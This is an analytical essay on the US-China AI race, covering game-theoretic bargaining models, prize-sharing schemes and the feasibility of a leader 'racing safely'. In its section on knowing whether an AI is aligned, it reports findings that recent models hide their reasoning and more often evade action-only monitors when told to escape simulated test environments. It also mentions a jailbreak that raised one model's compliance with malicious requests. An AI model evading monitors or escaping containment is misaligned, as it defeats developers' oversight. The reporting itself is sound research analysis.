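The atomic scientists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had to weigh beating a rival against avoiding an accident. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to study how the bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat more air and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

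Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the bomb research. According to Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), they agreed that the United States must never make the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled out such a disaster. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He gave an accident more weight than a rival, even though many of the scientists believed at the time that Germany was ahead of them.

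Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon found that Teller had overlooked an important source of heat loss, the energy that very hot gas radiates away. Bethe calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it, so any fire would go out. In a report dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller analysis and also found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. But they added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

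In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton apparently said that the Manhattan Project would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability and said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 5%, is more than 16,000 times the limit Compton may have applied.

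Some of the physicists thought the question had received too much attention. Robert Serber, who was at the Berkeley meeting, later complained that Oppenheimer should not have mentioned it to Compton, because it got into a document that went to Washington and officials there kept asking about it. He thought the scientists had settled the matter within hours and their superiors were wasting their time. But those repeated questions might have been the last chance to discover a mistake if Bethe had been wrong.

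The Manhattan Project went ahead in secret. Britain was a partner, but most of the governments whose people were at risk had no say, and neither did the public. Just before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

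Compton's promise to stop is encouraging, but he never had to keep it, because the answer allowed the work to continue. The scientists also had a well-defined question that known physics could answer. Even so, experts on similar problems could be badly wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Nobody has equations that could show whether a superintelligence would stay under control. A leader who made Compton's promise about AI would have to decide what evidence was good enough, and a race would put pressure on that decision.

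### What leaders say about winning and control

American leaders have often described AI safety as an obstacle to winning. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian governments. In an interview that May, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends in catastrophe, but when asked about a pause, he doubted that China would pause too.

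Trump has been more dismissive. ABC7 Chicago's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports remarks he made in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen", then added, "But whoever wins with AI wins." He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. In July he had told CNBC that AI needed some guardrails, but that "you want to do as little as possible", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

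Vance and Trump gave different reasons for racing. Vance doubted China, like a player in an assurance game who does not trust the other side, and evidence of Chinese restraint might ease that doubt. Trump said in Ireland that the catastrophe would not happen, a view on which Chinese restraint has no bearing. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but also that losing the American lead would threaten national security.

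Other leaders have put more emphasis on control. At Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody could confidently drive fast without working brakes. Xi said at the Washington summit in September 2026 that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. He treated control as a priority but assumed that the two countries could achieve it. In the United States, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for action to slow AI development.

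Public statements are poor evidence of what leaders privately believe. Trump was speaking two months before the midterm elections, and China has more to gain from a slower race because it is behind. What governments pay for and whom they punish would be better evidence.

### Bias or judgment?

A government may be right to pay more attention to its rival than to the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the payoff example, a state loses 80 if a rival dominates it and 500 in a catastrophe. If a government sees a 30% chance that its rival will come to dominate it, the expected loss is 24. A 1% chance of catastrophe adds an expected loss of only 5, so the rival deserves more attention. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from catastrophe rises to 50, and catastrophe deserves more. The expected losses are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 4.8%, which is close to the AI researchers' median estimate.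 With these payoffs, well-informed officials could reasonably disagree about which danger comes first.

Johnson and Tierney consider whether it may even be rational to exaggerate a threat, just as a smoke alarm goes off when someone burns the toast because missing a real fire would be much worse. They reply that leaders who deliberately followed this strategy should have left evidence of it in the archives, and historians have found little or none. They add that exaggerated fears have often damaged states' own interests by causing arms races and missed chances for peace.

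The smoke alarm argument has a further weakness when applied to AI. If missing a real danger is the worst mistake, a government should also have a very sensitive alarm for its own AI systems. Officials have sometimes set a very low threshold for acting on foreign threats. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the attacks of September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. An official who applied that rule to enemies but demanded proof before acting on a 5% chance of losing control of AI would apply a double standard, unless slowing AI had far greater downsides than the response to al-Qaeda.

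Researchers could test for this double standard by giving officials the same ambiguous report about an AI system that had escaped from a laboratory, telling half that the laboratory was American and half that it was Chinese. If officials simply thought such accidents unlikely to become catastrophes, the two groups should give similar answers. If the group told about a Chinese laboratory were much more alarmed, the researchers would have to check whether those officials had a good reason, such as doubts about Chinese safety practices.

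The available evidence suggests that many findings about students and members of the public also apply to governments. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental results from political elites with the corresponding results from ordinary citizens, and concluded in 2022 that scholars had overstated the differences between them. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments and found that groups were as biased as individuals. Giving a group a leader or making it more diverse did not significantly reduce the bias.

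These experiments leave out much of how governments make decisions. Officials can spend months on a decision, and agencies can challenge each other's assessments. Most of the research also comes from Western countries. Kahneman and Renshon mention a study in which Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians, so American and Chinese officials could differ in how confident they are that they can control their own technology.

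The most useful evidence would be each government's confidential, dated estimates of the danger from rivals and the danger of losing control of AI. Historians could check whether officials raised their estimate of the second danger after the 2026 incidents, and whether they reacted as strongly as they did to a surprise from a rival, such as DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so the estimates may be released too late to help correct a bias in the current race.

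## Competition over capability gains when catastrophe is avoided

Two governments that judged the danger of AI accurately and cooperated to avoid it would still compete over what safe AI could do for them. A system under human control could design weapons, break into computer networks and speed up economic growth for its owner. Avoiding a shared catastrophe does not change the gap between the two states' payoffs in Grieco's formula.

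Alignment can even make a rival's system more threatening, because an AI that follows orders is much more useful to an army than one that pursues its own goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Hearing that a rival's AI is safe will not reassure a government if "safe" only means that the AI reliably does what the rival wants.

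### Warheads and AI capability

Once both superpowers could retaliate against a nuclear attack, extra warheads added little to their security. With AI, there is no obvious level at which extra capability stops bringing an advantage. Better systems help build still better ones, and Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one.

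Nuclear deterrence may limit the value of an AI lead. A state with superior AI still could not safely attack a nuclear power unless it could find the other side's submarines or stop its missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In Powell's model, a rival's gains stop being a threat when war is too destructive to be worth fighting. If Fearon is right, states would therefore not have to fear the worst outcome, an attack by a rival with better AI. They could still use cyberattacks and economic pressure against each other. They also could not be sure that their deterrents were safe, because AI is much harder to count than missiles and tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

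### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that to cooperate, states must first choose one of many possible agreements and then stop each other from cheating on it. In the model, two states prefer either of two agreements to none but disagree about which is better. Each holds out, even though delay hurts both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that cheats gains until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

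A state keeps to the agreement if:

r × lag ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

Here z is what the state gets from the agreement each year, a is what it would get by cheating, c is its yearly loss if there is no cooperation, r is the rate at which it discounts the future, and the lag is how long cheating goes unnoticed. Suppose a is 10, r is 10% a year, and two states split a yearly benefit of 1 equally, so z is 0.5 for each. If each state would lose 1 a year after a breakdown, the agreement holds as long as inspectors would detect cheating within about 1.5 years. If each would lose 10 a year because both fear a catastrophe, the agreement holds with a lag of up to 7.4 years. A shared danger therefore makes a deal easier to keep. An unequal deal is harder to keep, because with c at 1, a state that received only 0.2 a year would cheat if it could escape detection for more than about 1.2 years.

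However, states also have more reason to haggle over a deal they expect to last. In Fearon's example, two states choose between two agreements whose value to each state differs by 1 a year, and each loses 5 a year without a deal. If both discount the future by 10% a year, they take up to a year on average to agree. If they discounted it by only 2%, the average delay could reach five years, because a better deal would be worth more to them and the losses from waiting would seem smaller.

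Fear of catastrophe shortens the delay. If each state lost 50 a year without a deal instead of 5, the average delay would fall from one year to about five weeks. This supports the argument from shared catastrophe, but it also gives governments a reason to hide their fear. In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses from delay, and the one that loses less holds out longer. If the possible losses range from 1 to 2 a year and the discount rate is 10%, a state that loses 1.2 a year is willing to hold out for 11 years, while one that loses 1.8 gives in after 14 months. A government that exaggerates the danger to persuade its rival to slow down may therefore understate it when negotiating terms.

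Both problems arose during the Cold War. By the early 1960s, the superpowers could use satellites to check limits on missiles without inspectors on the ground. When they later negotiated those limits, their main difficulty was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. American officials who expect chip restrictions to weaken China could make the same argument for delaying an AI agreement.

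Fearon also expects governments to bargain seriously only if they think they can enforce the result. Otherwise they may settle for vague declarations. The undefined "minimum guardrails" that Trump described in November fit this prediction, although early negotiations often produce vague language anyway.

### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a single number could measure AI capability, and that it doubles every year unless something limits it. The leader is at 200 and the laggard, a year behind, is at 100. The table shows where each would be after three years under three possible limits.

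| Limit | Leader | Laggard | Gap | Time the laggard needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 1 year |
| Freeze at current levels | 200 | 100 | 100 | Never reaches it |
| Equal ceiling of 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | Already level |
| Equal growth of 25% a year | 391 | 195 | 195 | 3.1 years |

A freeze makes a temporary lead permanent. An equal ceiling favours the laggard, which catches up after two years while the leader waits. Equal growth favours the leader, because the laggard has to double its capability to reach the leader's current level, and at 25% a year that takes 3.1 years instead of one.

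The laggard's choice also depends on what a state can do at a given level of capability. Suppose a state could disable its rival's nuclear forces once it reached 300. The leader would be the only state with that power for a year if there were no limit, and for about three years under equal growth. The laggard might then prefer a freeze, which would keep it in second place but also keep the leader below 300. If the leader wanted that power, it would prefer not to freeze.

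A freeze also tempts the lagging state to cheat so it can catch up, while an equal ceiling tempts the leader to cheat so it can stay ahead.

Real negotiators have no such number. A limit on computing power would favour the state with better algorithms, and a limit on test results would depend on unreliable tests. As in the missile talks, negotiators who disagreed about what to count would partly be disagreeing about which state should be ahead.

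### Sharing the prize

States would have less reason to fight over the terms if they lost less by coming second. Tan proposes giving the second mover a share of the value of an aligned AGI. The idea comes from the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing extremely large profits.

The table uses the earlier example, with a deployment cost (I) of 10, an 80% chance of alignment (π) and a loss of 100 for each state from a catastrophe. Above the racing threshold, a state would rather deploy first than come second. Above the break-even value, the first mover expects a gain.

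| Second mover's share | Racing threshold | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | None | 75 |

Giving away 40% brings the two values together at 62.5, so competition no longer pushes a state to deploy at a loss. Tan's planner would also deploy at this value. Giving away only 20% still leaves a wide range of values in which states race at an expected loss.

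With C as the cost of a catastrophe to each state, the share needed is:

(1 − π)C / (I + 2(1 − π)C)

If C were 1,000 instead of 100, the second mover would need about 49%. With an equal split, no state would want to go first, because the second mover would get the same share without paying for deployment. Each might then wait for the other even after deployment became worthwhile. Tan considers some extra delay a useful safety margin, since the benefits lost by waiting are finite and the world could recover them later.

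Income is easier to share than power. A leading state could send its rival 40% of the profits from AI and keep all the military advantage, but the rival would then depend on the leader to keep paying.

### Could a rival believe the promise?

Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. They identify two problems that also apply to a promise to share. A state makes the promise while it still needs other states' cooperation but may have to keep it when it no longer does. Its leaders or their aims may also change, so even a sincere promise may give a rival little evidence of what the state will do later.

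The usual ways of making a promise believable work poorly here. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit from it. Other countries may lose the power to punish a state that dominates them. A state also cannot prove its good intentions by spending money at the outset, because an aggressive state would spend as much to be left alone until it was strong enough to attack.

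A deposit that the leader would lose if it broke its word looks more promising, but if keeping its word meant handing over 40 units of value, the deposit would have to be worth more than 40 to the leader when the handover was due. Rapid AI-driven growth could make a sum that is enormous today seem trivial by then, and a dominant state might take its deposit back.

Developers could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. They could start by writing respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. But they cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have trouble confirming that there were no secret models without the restriction. Each model would also have to pass the restriction on to its successors. Patell and Guest warn that locking in a goal this way would conflict with the ability to correct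 AI systems, an ability many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Locking in the restriction to reassure a rival could therefore make loss of control more likely.

A promise can be useful even if a rival only partly believes it. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the leader will get it, and a 50% chance that the leader would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall chance of losing its independence this way is 12.5%, and a promise that halved the last figure would reduce the overall chance to about 6%. That might be enough to avert a preventive attack, which is Patell and Guest's aim. Persuading the rival to stop racing would probably take more reassurance, because racing is much less dangerous for the rival than starting a war with a nuclear power.

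Sharing in instalments would require less trust, because the rival would receive computing power or access to the leader's models along the way instead of having to wait until the leader had won. Fearon argues that relative gains block a deal only if states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their current balance of power. Regular instalments could preserve that balance, but the states would first have to agree on what it was. The leader would also have to give up part of its future lead before knowing whether its rival would keep the agreement.

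### Safety knowledge that also aids capability

A state that leads in AI has a direct reason to share safety knowledge, because an accident in its rival's laboratory could ruin it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances offer little competitive edge, and compares sharing them to Boeing and Airbus's collaboration on aviation safety. The comparison is useful for research that doesn't improve performance, but it is weaker for research that does, because a rival state could use that research to build better weapons, a risk Boeing doesn't face from Airbus.

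Some safety research makes AI more capable as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer, which makes it better behaved and more useful. Testers also need to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be. Telling a model to "think step by step" was one way to do this, and it improved results on many tasks.

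*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* compares the risks of four kinds of joint work.

| Joint work | What a rival might gain | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to check claims about AI systems | Details of hardware and security, or a hidden way to fake compliance | Check only agreed claims and develop the tools openly |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | Little, since they mostly record what both sides know | Leave out sensitive security topics |
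| Shared infrastructure | Software and computing power that also help capability research | Share general testing software |
| Testing methods | Ways to get the best performance from a model | Test for problems such as bias instead of skill at cyberattacks |

The paper considers the first two easier for rivals than the others. This is encouraging for an agreement on limits, which would need both. But the paper compares risks, not benefits, so the easiest work to share may not prevent many accidents. For example, testing only for bias would reveal little about whether a model might escape human control.

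Complex safety technologies were the hardest to share in the nuclear case too, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) stresses that sharing them takes a lot of trust. A complete alignment method might be both complex and useful for improving capabilities.

Sharing such a method could still be worthwhile. In the earlier payoff example, winning is worth 100, losing −80 and catastrophe −500. Suppose the overall risk of catastrophe is 20%, sharing the method would halve it, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The leader should share even if that reduces its chance of winning to about 37%. If the risk were only 2% and sharing still halved it, the leader should share only if its chance of winning stayed at about 67% or higher. Two governments with the same values could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about the risk.

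### If small leads matter less

The competition may be less intense if AI takes a long time to change armies and economies. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before people can use them. Suppose the leader's army takes six years to put a new AI system into service, while its rival's takes four. A rival a year behind in the laboratory would then have the system in service a year before the leader. Espionage could also erase a lead before it made much difference.

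If governments accepted this view, they would have less reason to haggle over a limit that gave one side a one-year lead. The argument is most persuasive for factories and conventional armies. But cyberattacks and AI research can use existing computers, so a lead there could matter much sooner.

Governments may also react to leads that have little military value. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the abilities of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, to American state power. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

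Slow adoption could also weaken the case for cooperation if it made a catastrophe less likely. In the first example of Grieco's formula, a state gained 25, its rival gained 60, and the state accepted the deal only if D, the shared loss that the deal avoided, exceeded 3. If slow adoption cut both gains to a tenth of their size, D would need to exceed only 0.3. The deal would become easier to accept only if D fell by a smaller proportion than the gains did.

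The danger from an AI system could come before its military advantages if the system can escape from a laboratory before any army has learned to use it, and the 2026 incidents did begin during testing. Cooperation would be easiest if the danger came that early and the advantages took years to follow, because neither government would have to give up much power in the near term to avoid a disaster.

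## Whether a leader that aligns its own AI can do without an agreement

A leading state might hope to avoid an AI catastrophe without negotiating an agreement with its rivals. It would get far enough ahead to give up part of its lead while it aligned its AI, then use that AI to protect itself from whatever its rivals built later. Under this plan, the shared danger is a reason to win the race carefully.

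A leader can begin safety work on its own, whereas an agreement works only if the rival believes in the danger, accepts the terms and lets inspectors in. The leader also has the most advanced systems to study, and those systems may be able to do much of the alignment research. If the work succeeds, the leader can offer its method to the rival from a position of strength.

### The plan since 2024

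Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for safe racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of a year or two would leave room for safety, unlike a lead of a month or two. He said the United States could use part of a long lead to put extra effort into alignment at the most dangerous stage. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei similarly discussed being two years ahead and spending six months of that lead on safety.

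Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and keeps them from training their models on the output of American ones. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, so companies on both sides feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead.

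In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing down in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also said that democracies acting alone could slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects.

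Amodei does not claim that a leader can do without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he backs talks with China alongside export controls. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If the talks fail, his plan becomes a form of safe racing.

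In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while setting this example, so other companies copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei acknowledges the tension. A leading company has more influence on the others, but it also accelerates the field.

### What has to go right

Safe racing can replace an agreement only if four conditions hold:

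1. The lead is longer than the time that safety work takes.
2. The leader can tell whether its AI is aligned.
3. The leader can contain an unsafe system that a laggard builds later.
4. Rivals do not steal the leader's AI, or attack it, before the leader is ready.

Suppose the leader has built a system that would be dangerous if misaligned, and its rival needs nine months to reach the same level. The leader pauses development for six months to work on alignment. The table shows how much of its lead remains when it finishes.

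| What happens | Leader finishes | Rival reaches the same level | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| After 4 months, the rival steals research methods that double its speed | Month 6 | Month 6.5 | Half a month |
| The same theft happens after 2 months | Month 6 | Month 5.5 | None (half a month late) |
| The rival steals the model itself after 2 months | Month 6 | Month 2 | None (4 months late) |
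| No theft, but safety work takes 12 months | Month 12 | Month 9 | None (3 months late) |

If the rival steals the methods after t months and then works s times as fast, it reaches the leader's level after t + (9 − t)/s months. When s is 2, the leader finishes aligning its AI in time only if the theft happens after the third month. Even without a theft, the leader has only three months to turn an aligned system into working defences.

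### How long the lead is

Estimates from 2026 put the American lead below nine months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the lead in research at a few months.

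These figures are rough. AISI's comparison covers one skill and counts from release dates, although companies on both sides have unreleased models. It also covers only models that anyone can download, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private. But if the lead is four to seven months, a leader that needs six months for safety will finish between two months after its rival catches up and one month before.

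The work may take much longer than six months. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the present lead and would use up most or all of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs an international agreement.

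A leader can't delay for longer than its lead by slowing down instead of stopping. If it is six months ahead and works at half speed, it stays ahead for a year, but it makes six months of progress in that year, so it has delayed by only six months. It can delay for longer if its rival slows down too, which would happen if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends heavily on American work. If the rival's speed fell to 80%, the lead would last 20 months and the leader could delay by 10.

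Some measures would cause delays short enough to fit within the present lead. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which by the same estimates would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. All these delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

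Parrack replies that computing power matters more than the length of the lead in months, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. One leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that speed, a country that had used its whole lead for safety work would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month, so it could rebuild a six-month lead in less than seven months. The gap in computing power may also grow. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

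This is the best reason to think the United States can risk slowing down. But the United States would be rebuilding its lead while the two sides were level, which is when Anthropic expects the pressure to skip safety tests to be strongest. The recovery would also come too late if the rival had already lost control of a dangerous system.

Any one company also has less time to wait than the national lead suggests, because a careful American company may be only weeks ahead of a less careful one. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that if one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain, and that antitrust law might stop the companies from coordinating. So to race safely, the leading country would still need an agreement among its own companies, or a government willing to impose one.

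ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. If they don't, a lead in 2028 is less valuable, and the United States loses less by giving up some of it to work on safety.

### When a leader can afford safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Their model is the basis for Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which a leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between the two states, e. The laggard limits s because it can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.

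Cutting corners to win gives the laggard almost s − Δ on average, and letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). It therefore accepts defeat as long as:

s ≤ Δ / e

Suppose full safety takes 12 months and the lead is nine, so Δ is 9/12, or 0.75. The laggard could win only by accepting a chance of disaster above 75%. If e is 0.6, the laggard would rather lose, so the leader can take the full 12 months even though its lead is only nine. If e is 0.9, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. The laggard would gamble if the leader took the full 12 months, so the leader has to cut its safety level to about 0.83, which leaves a 17% chance of disaster.

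A leader can therefore take more safety precautions when its rival fears defeat less, and promises about how it would treat a defeated rival could help as much as months of extra lead. The result also depends on the laggard believing that a rushed system would probably end in disaster. If the laggard thought the danger was small, it would rush whatever the leader promised.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can add to the danger, partly because the leader's margin over the second-best team tends to shrink as more teams join. If the teams' capabilities fall at random within some range, the leader is ahead by an average of a third of that range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five.

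### Knowing whether an AI is aligned

Extra time to align its AI helps a leader only if it can tell when the AI is aligned. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) states that "alignment is not solved". Developers therefore rely on monitors, often other AI systems, that read an AI agent's actions and its written reasoning. AISI found that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning reveals. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected.

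A model that is hard to monitor may still be aligned, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is misaligned, and an aligned system always passes its checks. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 7% if a misaligned system would pass 30% of the time, but only to about 13% if it would pass 60% of the time. A leader under pressure could easily treat the two results as equally reassuring.

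The leader would also have to repeat the alignment work for each new generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* points out that misalignment might appear only in later, more powerful systems. If every generation needs six months of safety work, a nine-month lead is enough for only one generation, unless the leader can rebuild its lead before the next.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could make a leader's judgment more reliable, because they would see how a company trained its models and would have less reason than the company to want the models to pass. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But evaluators need better tests as well as better access, and Singer describes the science of verifying AI companies' claims as nascent.

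### Containing a laggard's system

Even if the leader aligns its own AI, its rival may build a misaligned system a few months later. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, while American models complied with 8%. These tests measured resistance to misuse, so they are weak evidence about loss of control, but they suggest that a developer that is behind might take fewer precautions.

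Advocates of safe racing hope that the leader's AI could stop such a system. Parrack argues that with nine times the computing power, the United States could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker. The advantage could be even larger if some of that power went to research. For every unit of computing power in China, the United States would have nine. If China and one American project each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

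Having more defenders helps most when they can see an attack and each can stop part of it. It helps less against a new pathogen or an AI system that has already spread through the world's computers. The defence would also have to work repeatedly. If each of a laggard's projects has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, and the leader can contain three-quarters of such failures, each project leaves a 5% chance of ruin. Four such projects together leave about a 19% chance, even if the leader's own AI is perfectly safe.

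The leader could instead forbid its rival to build such systems and use its AI to enforce the ban, but this would be the domination that rivals fear. It could also give the rival its alignment method. That would be the safest option, but the rival would have to trust the method, accept any loss of speed and check it for hidden backdoors.

### Theft and attack

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can copy the leader's systems. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. Parrack therefore calls the American lead "functionally illusory".

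AI could help companies find and fix their own security flaws, though nobody yet knows whether it will help defenders more than attackers. A thief also needs enough chips to run a stolen model, so a laggard with a ninth of the leader's computing power could not use it on the same scale. Parrack sensibly suggests using a slower pace to secure the laboratories, but the months it takes to reduce the risk of theft would use up part of the lead that is also needed for alignment.

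A rival that could not steal the technology might try to stop the leader by force. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard objects that China could instead see its chance to act running out, and cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Both could be right, because an advantage might deter an attack once the leader had it, but the months spent building it would be the rival's last chance to act. Safe racing lengthens that period, because the leader stops for safety work just before it would become dominant.

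### How confidence can speed up a race

Progress in safety can encourage racing, a possibility Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the payoff example used earlier, two states can keep each other from racing when the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If alignment research halves the risk to 10%, racing becomes each state's best choice whatever the other does. Two states that would otherwise have held back now race, which raises their risk of catastrophe from zero to 10% and lowers each state's expected payoff from 0 to −41.

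More progress on safety would eventually solve this problem, because a race becomes better than mutual restraint once the risk of catastrophe falls below about 2%. The dangerous stage comes before that, when the risk is low enough that governments are tempted to race but still too high to justify it.

A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, the "saviour premium" in Tan's model. If the state puts its own chance of alignment at π_self and its rival's at π_rival, the premium is:

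D(π_self − π_rival)

The premium is the expected loss that the state prevents by deploying before its less careful rival. It grows with D, the loss a catastrophe would cause, so the states that fear catastrophe most may be the most eager to deploy first.

In the earlier example, where both sides have an 80% chance of alignment, a state prefers going first to coming second only if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If the state instead gives its rival a 75% chance and D is 100, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to 6.25. At 70%, the premium is 10 and the threshold falls to zero, so the state prefers going first if AGI has any positive value.

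The premium matters only if the rival is going to deploy. If both states would wait, neither needs to deploy to save the world from the other. The table shows how sure a state must be that its rival will wait before it should wait too. It uses the earlier case in which AGI is worth 30, and assumes throughout that the state puts its own chance of alignment at 80%.

| The state's estimate of its rival's chance of alignment | Trust needed if D = 100 | Trust needed if D = 1,000 |
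|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 4% |
| 70% | 67% | 23% |
| 60% | 74% | 37% |

A larger catastrophe still makes mutual waiting easier, but a state with little confidence in its rival's safety work continues to need considerable trust.

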